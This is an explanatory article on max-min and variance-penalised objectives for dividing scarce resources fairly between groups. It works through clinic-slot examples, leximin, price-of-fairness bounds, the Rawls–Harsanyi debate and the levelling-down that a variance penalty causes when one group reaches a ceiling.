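# Max-min and variance-penalised objectives for sharing benefits fairly between groups

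## The allocation problem and the two objectives

Fair allocation between groups is the problem of dividing a limited supply of something useful among people from different groups, taking into account how each group fares. The supply may be clinic appointments, places in a housing programme or drivers for ride requests. Often an algorithm does the dividing, and someone has to give it a formula that defines a good division. The groups are usually protected groups, meaning people whom law or policy protects from unfair treatment based on a shared characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability.

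The obvious objective, maximising the average benefit over everyone, can leave a group with nothing even when the average is high. Two alternatives are common. Under the max-min objective, a planner chooses the allocation that gives the least-benefited group as much as possible. Under the variance-penalised objective, the planner maximises the average minus a penalty that grows as the groups' benefits become more unequal. The two objectives are closely related, and on some problems they lead to the same allocation.

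### Budget, groups and benefit vector

A planner starts with a budget and with people sorted into groups. An allocation specifies what each person gets, and the feasible set contains every allocation the planner could carry out. The budget and smaller rules limit that set. *Fairness through Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) gives the example of a bank with a fixed lending fund. The loans cannot add up to more than the fund, and no applicant can receive more than they asked for. If the bank also refuses to make partial loans, each applicant gets the full sum or nothing. This makes the best allocation harder to compute, though one bank can usually still compute it for its current applicants.

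Every feasible allocation produces a benefit vector, which lists one number per group. Each number is a group benefit, the average gain of that group's members on some stated scale.

A clinic has 100 slots to divide between two groups of equal size, A and B. A slot given to A raises that group's benefit by 3 points on a health score, while a slot given to B raises B's by 1 point, perhaps because A's patients have a condition that responds quickly to treatment. If A gets x slots and B gets the rest, the benefit vector is (3x, 100 − x). *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2022) uses a similar problem, splitting 100 units among 20 to 40 people, each of whom turns a unit into benefit at a fixed rate between 1 and 10.

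### What counts as benefit

Before choosing an objective, a planner has to decide what the numbers in the benefit vector measure. In health care, they could measure how well off people end up (the final level) or how much better off they are than they would have been without help (the gain). A patient who would have ten good years without treatment and eleven with it has a high final level but a small gain.

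The UK's system for donated livers uses gain. *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), from NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs organ donation in the UK, defines transplant benefit as a patient's expected survival with a particular donated liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. For most adults on the waiting list, NHSBT scores this as the difference between two five-year survival estimates and offers livers in descending order of score. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated allocation by survival on the list, by survival after transplant, and by the combination of the two. These rankings can each favour a different patient. Suppose a transplant would extend one patient's survival from half a year to two years, a second's from one and a half years to four and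 a half, and a third's from three years to five. Ranking by need favours the first patient, ranking by gain the second, and ranking by survival after transplant the third.

Benefit is measured differently in other settings. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study scarce resources such as specialist appointments, which go to the people most likely to have some condition. They define a group's benefit as the expected number of true cases that the appointments reach, divided by the number of people in the group, and they describe this as a design choice. Dividing by the number of members who have the condition would give a different max-min allocation, with more appointments for groups in which the condition is common. *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021) studies a planner who faces requests one after another and must settle each immediately. It uses the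 fill rate, the fraction of a request that the planner satisfies. A food bank that asks for 20 boxes and gets 15 has a higher fill rate (three quarters) than one that asks for 200 and gets 100 (one half).

The same allocation can favour one group on one of these scales and a different group on another. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) compares four of them. Improvement is how much better a person does with the service they get than with the service that would help them least. Regret is how much worse they do than with the service that would help them most. The other two scales use ratios instead of differences. For any one person, improvement and regret add up to the difference in outcome between their best and worst services. So if that difference is larger on average in one group, an allocation that equalises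 average improvement between the groups must leave them with unequal average regret.

Mashiat and colleagues then looked for the conflict in the records of 3,375 households that a metropolitan area's homeless system served between 2007 and 2014. They measured benefit as the estimated probability that a household would not return to the system within two years. The average distance between best and worst service was 0.07 for households without children and 0.04 for households with them. Under the allocation that caseworkers had made, one of these groups came out ahead when measured by improvement and the other when measured by regret. The size of the gap depends on the statistical model used to estimate what each service would have done, but the conflict follows from the arithmetic wherever the distances differ.

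### Differences between groups, inside groups, and by chance

A variance-penalised objective penalises between-group variance, which measures how far the group averages lie from the overall average. It does not measure the spread of benefit within a group. Group A's average benefit is 75 points whether every member gains 75 or half gain 150 and the other half gain nothing.

The total variance across individuals equals the between-group variance plus the average variance inside groups, with each group weighted by its size. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) splits a related family of inequality indices in the same way. In its small illustration, ten people in three groups receive decisions from an algorithm, and the index of overall inequality is 0.2. Replacing each person's benefit with their group's average lowers the index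 to 0.025, so seven eighths of the inequality lies inside groups. The paper also proves that if the allocation with the least overall inequality is not also the one with the least between-group inequality, minimising the between-group part alone raises inequality inside groups by enough to raise the total.

Only some inequality measures split exactly into between-group and within-group parts. The Gini coefficient, the most familiar measure of income inequality, does not. According to *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026), the between-group and within-group figures in much empirical work are average marginal effects, which have a clear structural interpretation only when the measure splits exactly. The source of inequality matters in recommender systems, which share users' attention among the sellers or creators on a platform. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026),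 in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, compared ways of doing this on three datasets. When methods had similar total unfairness, it could come mostly from gaps between groups of providers or mostly from a few providers dominating within each group.

Chance is a separate problem. A planner rarely knows group benefits and has to estimate them from samples, and estimates scatter even when the truth is equal. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, work out the effect for measures of how much a model's accuracy varies across groups:

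$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average sampling variance}$$

Suppose both groups at the clinic truly gain 75 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 10. The true variance is 0, but the measured variance will average 100 under the formula that Lum and colleagues use, which divides by one less than the number of groups. Dividing by the number of groups gives 50. Either way, the objective penalises a gap that does not exist. The problem is worse for small groups, whose estimates are the noisiest, and combining characteristics quickly produces small groups. In a standard income dataset of tens of thousands of people, Lum and colleagues found combinations of race and gender with fewer than 50 members, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band with just one. After they corrected for sampling error, disparities in that dataset that had looked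 statistically significant no longer did. Sampling error also affects max-min, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is, on average, below the true lowest benefit, and the group that appears worst off may not be.

### The formulas

Write $b_g(x)$ for the benefit of group g under allocation x, and $w_g$ for that group's weight in the average. The weights add up to 1. Average benefit is

$$\bar b(x) = \sum_g w_g\, b_g(x)$$

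The max-min objective ignores the weights and selects, from the feasible set X, the allocation that solves

$$\max_{x \in X}\ \min_g\ b_g(x)$$

The variance-penalised objective is

$$\max_{x \in X}\ \Big[\ \bar b(x) - \lambda \sum_g w_g \big(b_g(x) - \bar b(x)\big)^2\ \Big]$$

where the sum is the between-group variance and λ (lambda), the penalty weight, sets how much average benefit the planner will give up to reduce it. At λ = 0 only the average remains.

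Max-min sometimes leaves several allocations tied with the same lowest benefit. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest group's benefit, then the third-lowest, and so on.

A planner can weight each group by its share of the population or weight all groups equally. Suppose one group holds 90 per cent of the people and gains 100 points, while a minority of 10 per cent gains 20. With population weights, the average is 92 and the variance is 576. With equal weights, the average falls to 60 and the variance rises to 1,600. The minority's poor result therefore lowers the variance-penalised objective much less under population weights, although each group's benefit is the same in both cases.

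Software can optimise both objectives efficiently when the constraints are linear. For max-min, the standard method adds a variable that no group's benefit may fall below, then maximises that variable. This is a linear programme, the easiest kind of large optimisation problem. The squared terms in the variance-penalised objective make it a quadratic programme, which is a little harder to solve but still routine.

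### Three answers for the clinic

With equal weights, average benefit at the clinic is (3x + 100 − x)/2 = 50 + x, so moving one slot from B to A raises the average by one point. A planner who maximises only this average gives A all 100 slots, and the benefit vector is (300, 0).

Max-min maximises the lower of the two benefits. A's benefit rises with x and B's falls, so the lower one peaks where they are equal. Solving 3x = 100 − x gives x = 25 and benefits of (75, 75). Giving A one more slot would lower B's benefit to 74, and giving A one fewer would lower A's to 72. B gets three quarters of the slots even though it gains less from each one than A does.

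For the variance penalty, start with the gap between the groups, 3x − (100 − x) = 4x − 100. Each group lies half that distance from the average, so the variance is (2x − 50)² and the planner maximises

$$50 + x - \lambda(2x - 50)^2$$

Moving another slot to A adds 1 to the average and adds about 4λ(2x − 50) to the penalty. The best x is where the two cancel:

$$4\lambda(2x - 50) = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 25 + \frac{1}{8\lambda}$$

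With λ = 0.005 the last term is 25, so each group gets 50 slots and the benefits are (150, 50). The score is 100 − 0.005 × 2,500 = 87.5. The equal-benefit split scores 75, and giving every slot to A scores 37.5.

| Objective | Slots for A | Benefits (A, B) | Average benefit | Between-group variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alone | 100 | (300, 0) | 150 | 22,500 |
| Variance-penalised, λ = 0.005 | 50 | (150, 50) | 100 | 2,500 |
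| Max-min | 25 | (75, 75) | 75 | 0 |

When λ is 1/600 or less, the formula gives A 100 slots or more, so A gets every slot and the penalty has no effect. As λ rises above 1/600, x falls towards 25, the max-min split. Max-min gives up half of the total benefit the clinic could have produced, a loss that economists call the price of fairness.

All three answers lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of allocations in which no group can gain without another losing. Here the frontier is every division that uses all 100 slots. An allocation that leaves ten slots empty is inside the frontier, because a group could use them without any other group losing. Pareto efficiency is a yes-or-no test, as *Sequential Fair Allocation of Limited Resources under Stochastic Demands* (2020) notes, so it can rule out waste but cannot choose between (300, 0) and (75, 75). On some problems, though not this one, a variance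 penalty can favour a point inside the frontier by lowering a better-off group's benefit without raising anyone else's (levelling down).

Changing the scale on which benefit is measured can change the allocation as much as changing the objective. If the planner measures each group's benefit as a share of the most it could have received, 300 points for A and 100 for B, max-min gives each group 50 slots and each reaches half its maximum. In points that is (150, 50), the same result as the variance penalty with λ = 0.005 on the original scale. Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a normalisation of this kind, which divides the true cases reached in a group by the number reachable if that group had the whole budget. If instead group B starts 40 points ahead in health and the planner applies max-min to final levels, then 3x = 140 − x, so A gets 35 slots and both groups finish at 105. Someone who saw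 only the slot counts could not tell whether the planner had changed the objective or the scale.

### Where the two objectives sit

*A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) surveys the wider set of formulas to which max-min and the variance penalty belong. One family consists of inequality measures, such as the Gini coefficient or the standard deviation divided by the mean, which a planner minimises when equality itself is the goal. A second family, which includes max-min and leximin, gives priority to the worst off. John Rawls gave the classic defence of this priority, though he meant it for the design of social institutions rather than for every division of goods. A third family combines efficiency and fairness in a single welfare function. It includes alpha fairness, in which one parameter moves the objective from maximising the total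 (at zero) towards max-min (as it grows without limit), and threshold rules, which switch between these two objectives when the loss in total benefit from fairness, or the degree of inequality, passes a set point. The variance-penalised objective belongs to this third family because it combines an average with an inequality measure. The survey also covers parity conditions common in machine learning, such as equal selection rates across groups.

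Chen and Hooker's main complaint about weighted combinations is that the weight is hard to interpret, and this applies strongly to λ. Benefit at the clinic is measured in points and variance in squared points, so λ = 0.005 has meaning only relative to that scale. If the clinic recorded the same health gains in tenths of a point, every benefit would be ten times as large, and the planner would need λ = 0.0005 to reach the same allocation. Max-min has no parameter to set and gives the same allocation in either unit.

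A planner also has to choose an inequality measure, and most of the differences between measures don't appear in a two-group example. Tsang and Shehadeh list eight measures that planners commonly subtract from total benefit, including the range, the Gini deviation and the standard deviation. With two groups, all eight are constant multiples of the gap between the groups, so swapping one for another only rescales the penalty weight. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is not on their list, and it penalises wide gaps disproportionately. With four or more groups, only two pairs of the eight remain interchangeable. In Tsang and Shehadeh's 100-unit experiments, the allocations under the Gini deviation and under the average absolute deviation generally moved further from those under the largest single deviation as the number of people grew.

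## How the max-min objective allocates

The max-min objective ranks allocations by the benefit to the worst-off group. At the clinic, where each of the 100 slots is worth 3 points to group A or 1 point to group B, the benefit vector (75, 75) beats (150, 50) because its lowest benefit is 75 rather than 50. A's loss of 75 points does not affect the comparison, and neither would a loss of 7,500.

### Raising the lowest group

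The simplest way to find a max-min allocation is to give out the resource one unit at a time, always to the group that is currently lowest. At the clinic, the first slot lifts A to 3 points and the next three bring B level. Repeating this cycle 25 times uses up the slots, with 25 going to A and 75 to B, and leaves both groups on 75 points.

Engineers call this method water-filling. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, apply it to a programme that sends a limited number of blood-sugar monitors each month to patients with diabetes. The planner divides each month's supply between groups of patients, whose health changes from month to month whether or not they receive a monitor. Water-filling finds the highest possible floor as long as extra units never make a group worse off and one group's units don't affect another group. If the highest achievable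 floor is 75 points, a group already at 75 gets nothing more until all the others reach 75, so no unit goes to a group that could reach the floor without it.

Computing exactly how much a group could gain from a given supply of monitors takes too long, so Killian and colleagues use an upper bound that is quick to compute. They prove a limit on the error for patients who all start in the same state and respond in the same way, but that limit reaches zero only when there are enough monitors for everyone.

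Water-filling breaks down if one unit can help several groups at once, or if side rules restrict who can get what. The linear programme mentioned earlier still works in these cases:

$$\text{maximise } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad b_g(x) \ge t \ \text{ for every group } g, \quad x \in X$$

The solver finds the largest floor t for which some allocation meets every constraint. For the clinic, the constraints are 3x ≥ t and 100 − x ≥ t. Adding the first to three times the second gives 300 ≥ 4t, so no allocation can lift both groups above 75. Setting x = 25 gives both groups exactly 75.

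Some software can only maximise a weighted average of the group benefits. Training a machine-learning model usually works this way. A planner can still reach the max-min allocation by running the software many times and changing the weights between runs:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Find the allocation with the highest weighted average.
3. Cut each group's weight, with a deeper cut the more the group gained.
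4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, then average the allocations from all the runs.

Suppose the clinic's planner multiplies each group's weight by $e^{-0.001b}$ after every run, where b is the group's benefit in that run. In the first run a slot counts for three times as much in A as in B, so A gets all 100. The benefit vector is (300, 0), and A's weight falls by 26 per cent while B's stays the same. After four such runs, B's weight is 3.3 times A's, so a slot counts for more in B and B gets all 100. Soon A gets all the slots in one run out of four, and B gets them in the rest. No single run produces a sensible allocation, but the average allocation moves towards 25 slots for A and 75 for B. Average benefits are (84, 72) after 100 runs and (75.9, 74.7) after 1,000.

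Researchers often describe this procedure as a game in which one player chooses the allocation to raise the weighted average and an adversary chooses the weights to lower it. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) gives *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana and colleagues, 2021) as an example of this approach to fairness between groups.

All of these methods become harder to use when the resource comes in whole pieces that people value differently, such as flats in different neighbourhoods. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) explains that the difficulty depends on the number of items. If there are exactly as many items as recipients, a computer can find the best floor quickly. It picks a trial floor, keeps only the pairings of person and item worth at least that much, and checks whether they are enough to give everyone an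 item. If so, it tries a higher floor, and if not, a lower one. With more items than recipients, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even guaranteeing more than half of the best possible floor is NP-hard.

### Ties and leximin

Once the lowest group can gain no more, max-min scores all the remaining allocations equally. Suppose the clinic also serves a group C, which gains 2 points per slot, and only 40 people in group B can use a slot, so B's benefit stops at 40 points. Lifting all three groups to 40 points takes 40 slots for B, 20 for C and just over 13 for A. The planner could give the other 27 or so slots to A or C, or leave them empty, and the lowest benefit would still be 40. A linear-programme solver may return any of these allocations, including the one that leaves the slots empty. Simple water-filling would keep offering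 slots to B, which cannot use them.

Leximin removes the tie. The planner finds the highest floor, fixes the benefit of every group that cannot rise above it, and then raises the floor for the remaining groups. Each round settles at least one group, so there are never more rounds than groups. In the example, B keeps its 40 slots, and A and C share the other 60. Their benefits are equal when A gets 24 slots and C gets 36, which gives the benefit vector (72, 40, 72). The vector (120, 40, 40) has a higher total, 200 against 184, and the same lowest benefit. Leximin ranks it lower because its second-lowest benefit is 40 rather than 72.

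According to Han and colleagues, plain max-min with more than two groups can select an allocation even when another would give some groups more and the rest the same, which leximin never does. They leave open how to compute leximin efficiently when the planner is choosing a prediction model rather than dividing up slots, and the difficulty grows with the number of groups.

### Rawls and Harsanyi

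In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued for giving the worst-off complete priority. He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or position in it. Rawls argued that they would have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any given position, and would choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. He called this rule the difference principle. Its more detailed version is leximin applied to individuals.

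The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, and he rejected Rawls's way of choosing. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gives the example of a New Yorker who has a dull, badly paid job offer at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it favours the dull job because the plane might crash, however unlikely that is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi thought that people who did not know their place in society should assume an equal chance of being anyone in it, which leads them to choose the highest average. He argued that maximin still relies on probabilities, because using it amounts to treating the worst position as certain, or nearly so.

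At the clinic, Harsanyi's rule favours the vector (300, 0), because a patient with an equal chance of being in A or B would expect 150 points from it and 75 from (75, 75). Rawls's rule favours (75, 75). But Harsanyi averaged utility rather than points, and utility means how much an outcome matters to the person who gets it. If health gains matter less to patients after the first hundred points or so, his rule would also move slots to B.

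Harsanyi's main moral objection is that the difference principle allows any loss to others, however large, for any gain to the worst-off, however small. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer even if treated. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate of the two. That conclusion depends on identifying the worst-off person before anyone gets the drug. If the doctor instead compares outcomes in remaining years of life, whoever goes untreated has almost none, so the two choices tie under max-min, and leximin gives the drug to the patient who would live longer.

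Another of Harsanyi's examples is harder to answer. A society has resources left over that can either teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional ability or pay for training that would bring a severely disabled person a trivial improvement. The disabled person is worse off than the mathematician whichever option is chosen, so the difference principle requires spending the resources on the training.

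Rawls thought implications like these were acceptable. In his view, passing over the worst-off because others would gain more treats them merely as a means to other people's ends. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a resource they never owned does not use them as a means, and that if it did, the objection would apply even more strongly to denying someone a large benefit to give another person a small one. In 1974 Rawls gave a different answer. He said maximin "is a macro not a micro principle" and was not meant for a doctor's treatment of patients or a university's treatment of students. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". A health service faces the doctor's choice on a national scale when it must choose between hundreds of thousands of patients who would benefit greatly and hundreds of thousands who would benefit slightly.

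Harsanyi is right that the number of people makes no difference. Rawls's distinction is stronger if it separates the rules that shape people's lifetime prospects from individual decisions made under those rules. But allocating places in a clinic or a housing programme is a decision of the second kind, so a planner who uses max-min there needs some other justification. Harsanyi himself gave a practical one. He thought max-min a useful approximation in areas such as income tax because it needs fewer detailed comparisons of how much different people gain. He also thought his theory and Rawls's would recommend much the same policies in most everyday situations.

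### Groups that gain little from the resource

The situation Harsanyi described occurs whenever the lowest group is also the one that the resource helps least. Killian and colleagues give an extreme case with two groups sharing a budget. With b units, the first group gets a benefit of C(b + 1) and the second gets ε(b + 1), where C is very large and ε is very small. The second group is always the lower one, so max-min gives it everything. Suppose C is 100, ε is 0.01 and the budget is 9 units. Max-min produces benefits of 100 and 0.1, while giving the whole budget to the first group produces 1,000 and 0.01. Max-min therefore lowers the first group's benefit by 900 to raise the second's by 0.09, and the first group's benefit is still a thousand times the second's.

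The effect also appears with ordinary numbers. In another example from Killian and colleagues, b units give the first group a benefit of 2b + 1 or the second group a benefit of 4(b + 1), and the planner has two whole units to allocate. Giving both to the second group produces benefits of (1, 12) and the highest total, 13. Max-min gives both to the first group, which produces (5, 4) and a total of 9. Killian and colleagues also consider maximum Nash welfare, which selects the allocation with the largest product of group benefits. It gives one unit to each group, which produces (3, 8) and a total of 11.

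A group may also seem to gain little because the planner knows little about its members. Bachmat and Livni Navon study this case for scarce appointments that go to people whom a predictor rates as likely to have a condition. They call a group tail-dominant if, at every threshold above some level of risk, a larger share of its members than of the other group's are predicted to exceed the threshold. They prove that max-min gives appointments to at least as large a share of the other group, and usually a larger one, because each appointment there finds fewer cases and the group needs more appointments to find as many.

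Suppose there are 100 appointments for two groups of 1,000 people, and 80 people in each group have the condition. In the first group, the predictor picks out 100 people who each have an 80 per cent chance of having it. In the second, it gives everyone the same 8 per cent chance. Sending every appointment to the first group finds 80 cases. Max-min sends about 9 appointments to the first group and 91 to the second, and finds about 7 cases in each. That is between 14 and 15 cases in all, or 82 per cent fewer. If the condition were a tenth as common in both groups and there were a tenth as many appointments, max-min would find 98 per cent fewer.

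As the condition and the appointments become rarer still, an appointment in the second group yields almost no cases, and the loss approaches 100 per cent. Bachmat and Livni Navon measure the price of fairness as the highest total divided by the total under the fair rule, and this ratio has no upper limit. Better information would help more than any change of rule. If the predictor worked as well for the second group as for the first, max-min would give each group 50 appointments, and 40 cases would be found in each.

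Proportional fairness limits the loss in total benefit. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of the group benefits, weighted by group size, which is the same as maximising their product when the groups are of equal size. In the example, each group gets 50 appointments, which find 40 cases in the first group and 4 in the second. That is 55 per cent of the highest total, or just over 50 per cent in the version with the rarer condition. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that with two groups of equal size, proportional fairness always keeps at least half of the highest total, minus an allowance for errors in the predictor's probabilities. This is because no move away from a proportionally fair allocation can produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. Neither group can lose more than 100 per cent, so neither can gain more than 100 per cent, and the total cannot more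 than double.

When the groups differ in size, the guaranteed fraction is the population share of the group the predictor knows more about. If that group is a tenth of the population, the guarantee is only a tenth. Bachmat and Livni Navon also show that with m ≥ 2 groups, equalising the share of reachable cases found in each group keeps at least 1/m of the highest total.

They also connect proportional fairness with max-min by proving that the proportional-fairness score equals the logarithm of average benefit minus a distance between the groups' shares of the population and their shares of the total benefit. In their setting, this distance is zero at the max-min allocation, where all groups benefit equally. The score therefore has the form of an average with a penalty for inequality, but on a logarithmic scale, where proportional changes count rather than absolute ones.

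### How large the loss can be

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, give a limit on the price of fairness that needs few details of the problem. They assume that every party could reach the same maximum benefit if it had the whole resource, and that the possible benefit vectors form a convex set, so that any mixture of two of them is also possible. Their general formula covers the whole alpha-fairness family. For max-min with n parties it reduces to

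$$\text{price of fairness} \le 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$$

Setting α to 1 in the same formula gives the limit for proportional fairness.

| Number of parties | Largest loss under max-min | Largest loss under proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 5 | 44% | 31% |
| 10 | 67% | 47% |

Losses close to these limits can happen in ordinary problems. Bertsimas and colleagues use a computer network in which short connections use one link each and long connections use all of them. Suppose there are five links that can each carry one unit of traffic, with one short connection on each link and five long connections. Giving all the capacity to the short connections carries 5 units. Max-min gives each of the ten connections a sixth of a unit, because six connections share every link, and the total is 1.67 units. The loss is two thirds, almost exactly the limit for ten parties.

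Choosing a smaller α protects the total but risks leaving the lowest party with less. Bertsimas and colleagues show that, in the worst case with $n$ parties, the total is a fraction of the highest possible total proportional to $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, while the lowest party receives a fraction of its max-min benefit proportional to $n^{-1/\alpha}$. With α = 1, these fractions are proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/n$, so the lowest party's fraction shrinks faster as the number of parties grows.

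The clinic loses 50 per cent of its total under max-min. The 11 per cent limit for two parties does not apply because it assumes equal maximums, and A could reach 300 points with every slot while B could reach only 100. Bertsimas and colleagues also give a limit for unequal maximums, which depends on the ratio between the highest and the lowest. With two groups and a ratio of 3 it is 51 per cent, so the clinic is close to the worst case. With a ratio of 10 it is 82 per cent, which matches the loss in the appointments example, where the predictor finds ten times as many cases per appointment in one group as in the other. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) and its earlier version, *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024), refine these results. The max-min limit is exact when the maximums are equal, and the earlier version also derives an exact limit for unequal maximums.

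Limits of this kind describe the worst case, and in some large markets the loss almost disappears. Glazner and Leshem assume that each recipient's benefit from each item is an independent random draw from one distribution in which very large values are rare enough. They prove that the price of max-min fairness tends to zero as the numbers of recipients and items grow in proportion, and also as the number of items grows while the number of recipients stays fixed. In the second case, if each item goes to the recipient who values it most, everyone gets about the same number of items, so the allocation with the highest total is already nearly equal.

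The loss may shrink slowly, however. With 1,000 recipients, 1,000 items and exponentially distributed benefits, Glazner and Leshem's formula puts the lowest benefit at about 5.0, while the highest possible average is about 7.5, so their argument guarantees only that the loss is at most about a third. The more important restriction is the assumption that everyone's benefits come from the same distribution. This rules out one group responding worse than another, which is the main cause of large losses at the clinic.

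### Changing the scale

Two alternatives to counting points compare each group's gain with the most it could have gained. Relative improvement is the fraction of that maximum the group reaches, and max-min on this scale gave each group at the clinic 50 slots. Regret is the number of points by which the group falls short of its maximum, and the planner minimises the largest regret. At the clinic, A's regret is 300 − 3x and B's is x, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 75.

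| What the planner equalises at the clinic | Slots for A | Benefits in points (A, B) | Loss from the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 25 | (75, 75) | 50% |
| Share of each group's maximum | 50 | (150, 50) | 33% |
| Regret | 75 | (225, 25) | 17% |

Of the two scales measured in points, gain favours B and regret favours A. Equalising gains takes B most of the way to its small maximum and leaves A far below its large one. Equalising regrets does the reverse, because the group with the larger possible gain also has the larger possible regret.

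The price of fairness also depends on the scale. If the planner records each group's benefit as a percentage of its maximum, every split of the 100 slots adds up to 100 percentage points, so max-min loses nothing. The 50 per cent loss on the original scale is real only if a point for A is worth as much as a point for B. Bertsimas and colleagues similarly justify assuming equal maximums by noting that planners often rescale benefits to make them comparable between parties.

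Han and colleagues found the same effect in income data from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. They fitted one linear model to predict workers' incomes from their age and measured how much it improved each group's predictions over guessing the average. In North Dakota, age is about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest regret gave non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement but gave white workers −74 per cent, which is worse than guessing the average. Maximising the lowest relative improvement gave both groups 57 per cent.

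Because the groups share a single model, fitting it closely to one group can worsen its predictions for another and leave that group worse off than before. Maximising the lowest relative improvement prevents this whenever the planner could have kept the starting model. Keeping it gives every group an improvement of zero, so the lowest improvement under the best allocation is at least zero.

For two groups, Han and colleagues show that this rule is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, proposed in 1975 for dividing a gain between two bargainers. It is the only rule that treats the groups symmetrically, wastes nothing, does not depend on the units used to measure each group's benefit, and never makes a group worse off when new options appear that leave the other group's maximum unchanged. With more than two groups, no rule meets all four conditions, and Han and colleagues use leximin with a weaker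 version of the last one.

Possible improvement often differs widely between groups, though North Dakota is an extreme case. Han and colleagues fitted models for 400 combinations of state, predictive feature and division of workers by sex or race. In 26 per cent of them, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's. Only 27 per cent were close to balanced, with the first group's possible improvement between 0.8 and 1.25 times the second's.

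## How the variance penalty allocates

Under max-min, only the lowest group's benefit affects the choice, apart from ties. The variance-penalised objective gives every group a weight that depends on how far above or below the average it is. If a group is far enough above the average, the planner's score rises when that group loses some of its benefit, even if nobody else gains.

### What one more point is worth

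Suppose group i gains a small amount and every other group stays the same. For each point gained, average benefit rises by $w_i$, the group's weight. The between-group variance changes by $2w_i(b_i - \bar b)$, so it grows if the group is above the average and shrinks if it is below. The gain also moves the average itself, but this has no further effect on the variance, because the weighted distances from the average always add up to zero. Subtracting λ times the change in variance from the change in the average gives the group's marginal weight:

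$$w_i\,\big[\,1 + 2\lambda(\bar b - b_i)\,\big]$$

A group exactly at the average has a marginal weight equal to its share of the population. For three groups of equal size with benefits of 100, 60 and 20, and λ = 0.005, the average is 60 and the marginal weights are 0.2, 0.33 and 0.47. An extra point of benefit for the lowest group is therefore worth more than twice as much as one for the highest. The marginal weights always add up to 1, so the penalty only shifts weight between groups.

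The formula also shows where the planner stops at the clinic. A slot gives 3 points to group A or 1 point to group B, so it raises the score equally in either group when a point for A counts a third as much as a point for B. The two weights add up to 1, so they must be 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. With λ = 0.005, the weights reach these values at (150, 50), where A is 50 points above the average and B is 50 below. As long as both groups get slots, the planner stops at these same weights for any λ, with a gap of 1/(2λ) between the groups. The gap shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so the penalty alone does not produce the equal split of (75, 75) at any finite λ.

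A group's marginal weight is zero when its benefit exceeds the average by 1/(2λ), and negative when it exceeds the average by more. With λ = 0.005, the threshold is 100 points above the average. With two equally weighted groups, the average is halfway between them, so the higher group reaches the threshold when it is 200 points ahead of the lower one.

With population weights, the gap at which a group reaches the threshold depends on the group's size. Suppose one of the two groups has 90 per cent of the people and λ is still 0.005. The average stays close to the large group's benefit, so the large group reaches the threshold only when it is 1,000 points ahead, while the small group reaches it when 111 points ahead. A planner who uses population weights will therefore hold back a better-off minority at a much smaller gap than a better-off majority.

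### A group that has reached its ceiling

A negative weight does no harm at the clinic as long as B can use more slots, because the planner stops adding to A while A's weight is still 0.25. The outcome changes if B's benefit is capped, for example at 20 points because only 20 people in group B can use a slot.

Leximin fills B's 20 places and gives the other 80 slots to A, which produces (240, 20). With λ = 0.01, the variance-penalised objective also gives B its 20 slots, but extra points for A raise the score only until A is 1/λ = 100 points ahead. A reaches that lead at 120 points, using 40 slots, so the planner leaves the remaining 40 empty and the result is (120, 20). A gets 120 points fewer than under leximin, with no gain for B.

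The leximin allocation has an average of 130 and a variance of 12,100, so it scores 130 − 121 = 9. The allocation with 40 empty slots has an average of 70 and a variance of 2,500, so it scores 70 − 25 = 45. Even (20, 20), which leaves 73 slots empty, scores 20, which is higher than the leximin allocation.

| λ | Slots for A | Slots for B | Empty slots | Benefits (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 0 | (262.5, 12.5) |
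| 0.004 | 80 | 20 | 0 | (240, 20) |
| 0.005 | 73.3 | 20 | 6.7 | (220, 20) |
| 0.01 | 40 | 20 | 40 | (120, 20) |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 20 | 66.7 | (40, 20) |

Raising λ from 0.002 to 0.004 moves slots from A to B, as the planner intended. Once B is full, raising λ further only takes slots from A and leaves them empty. Filling the empty slots would lower the score under the variance penalty at λ = 0.01, but would not change it under max-min.

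Ceilings of this kind are common. A group may contain a limited number of people with a condition, and a benefit measured as a probability or a fill rate cannot exceed 1.

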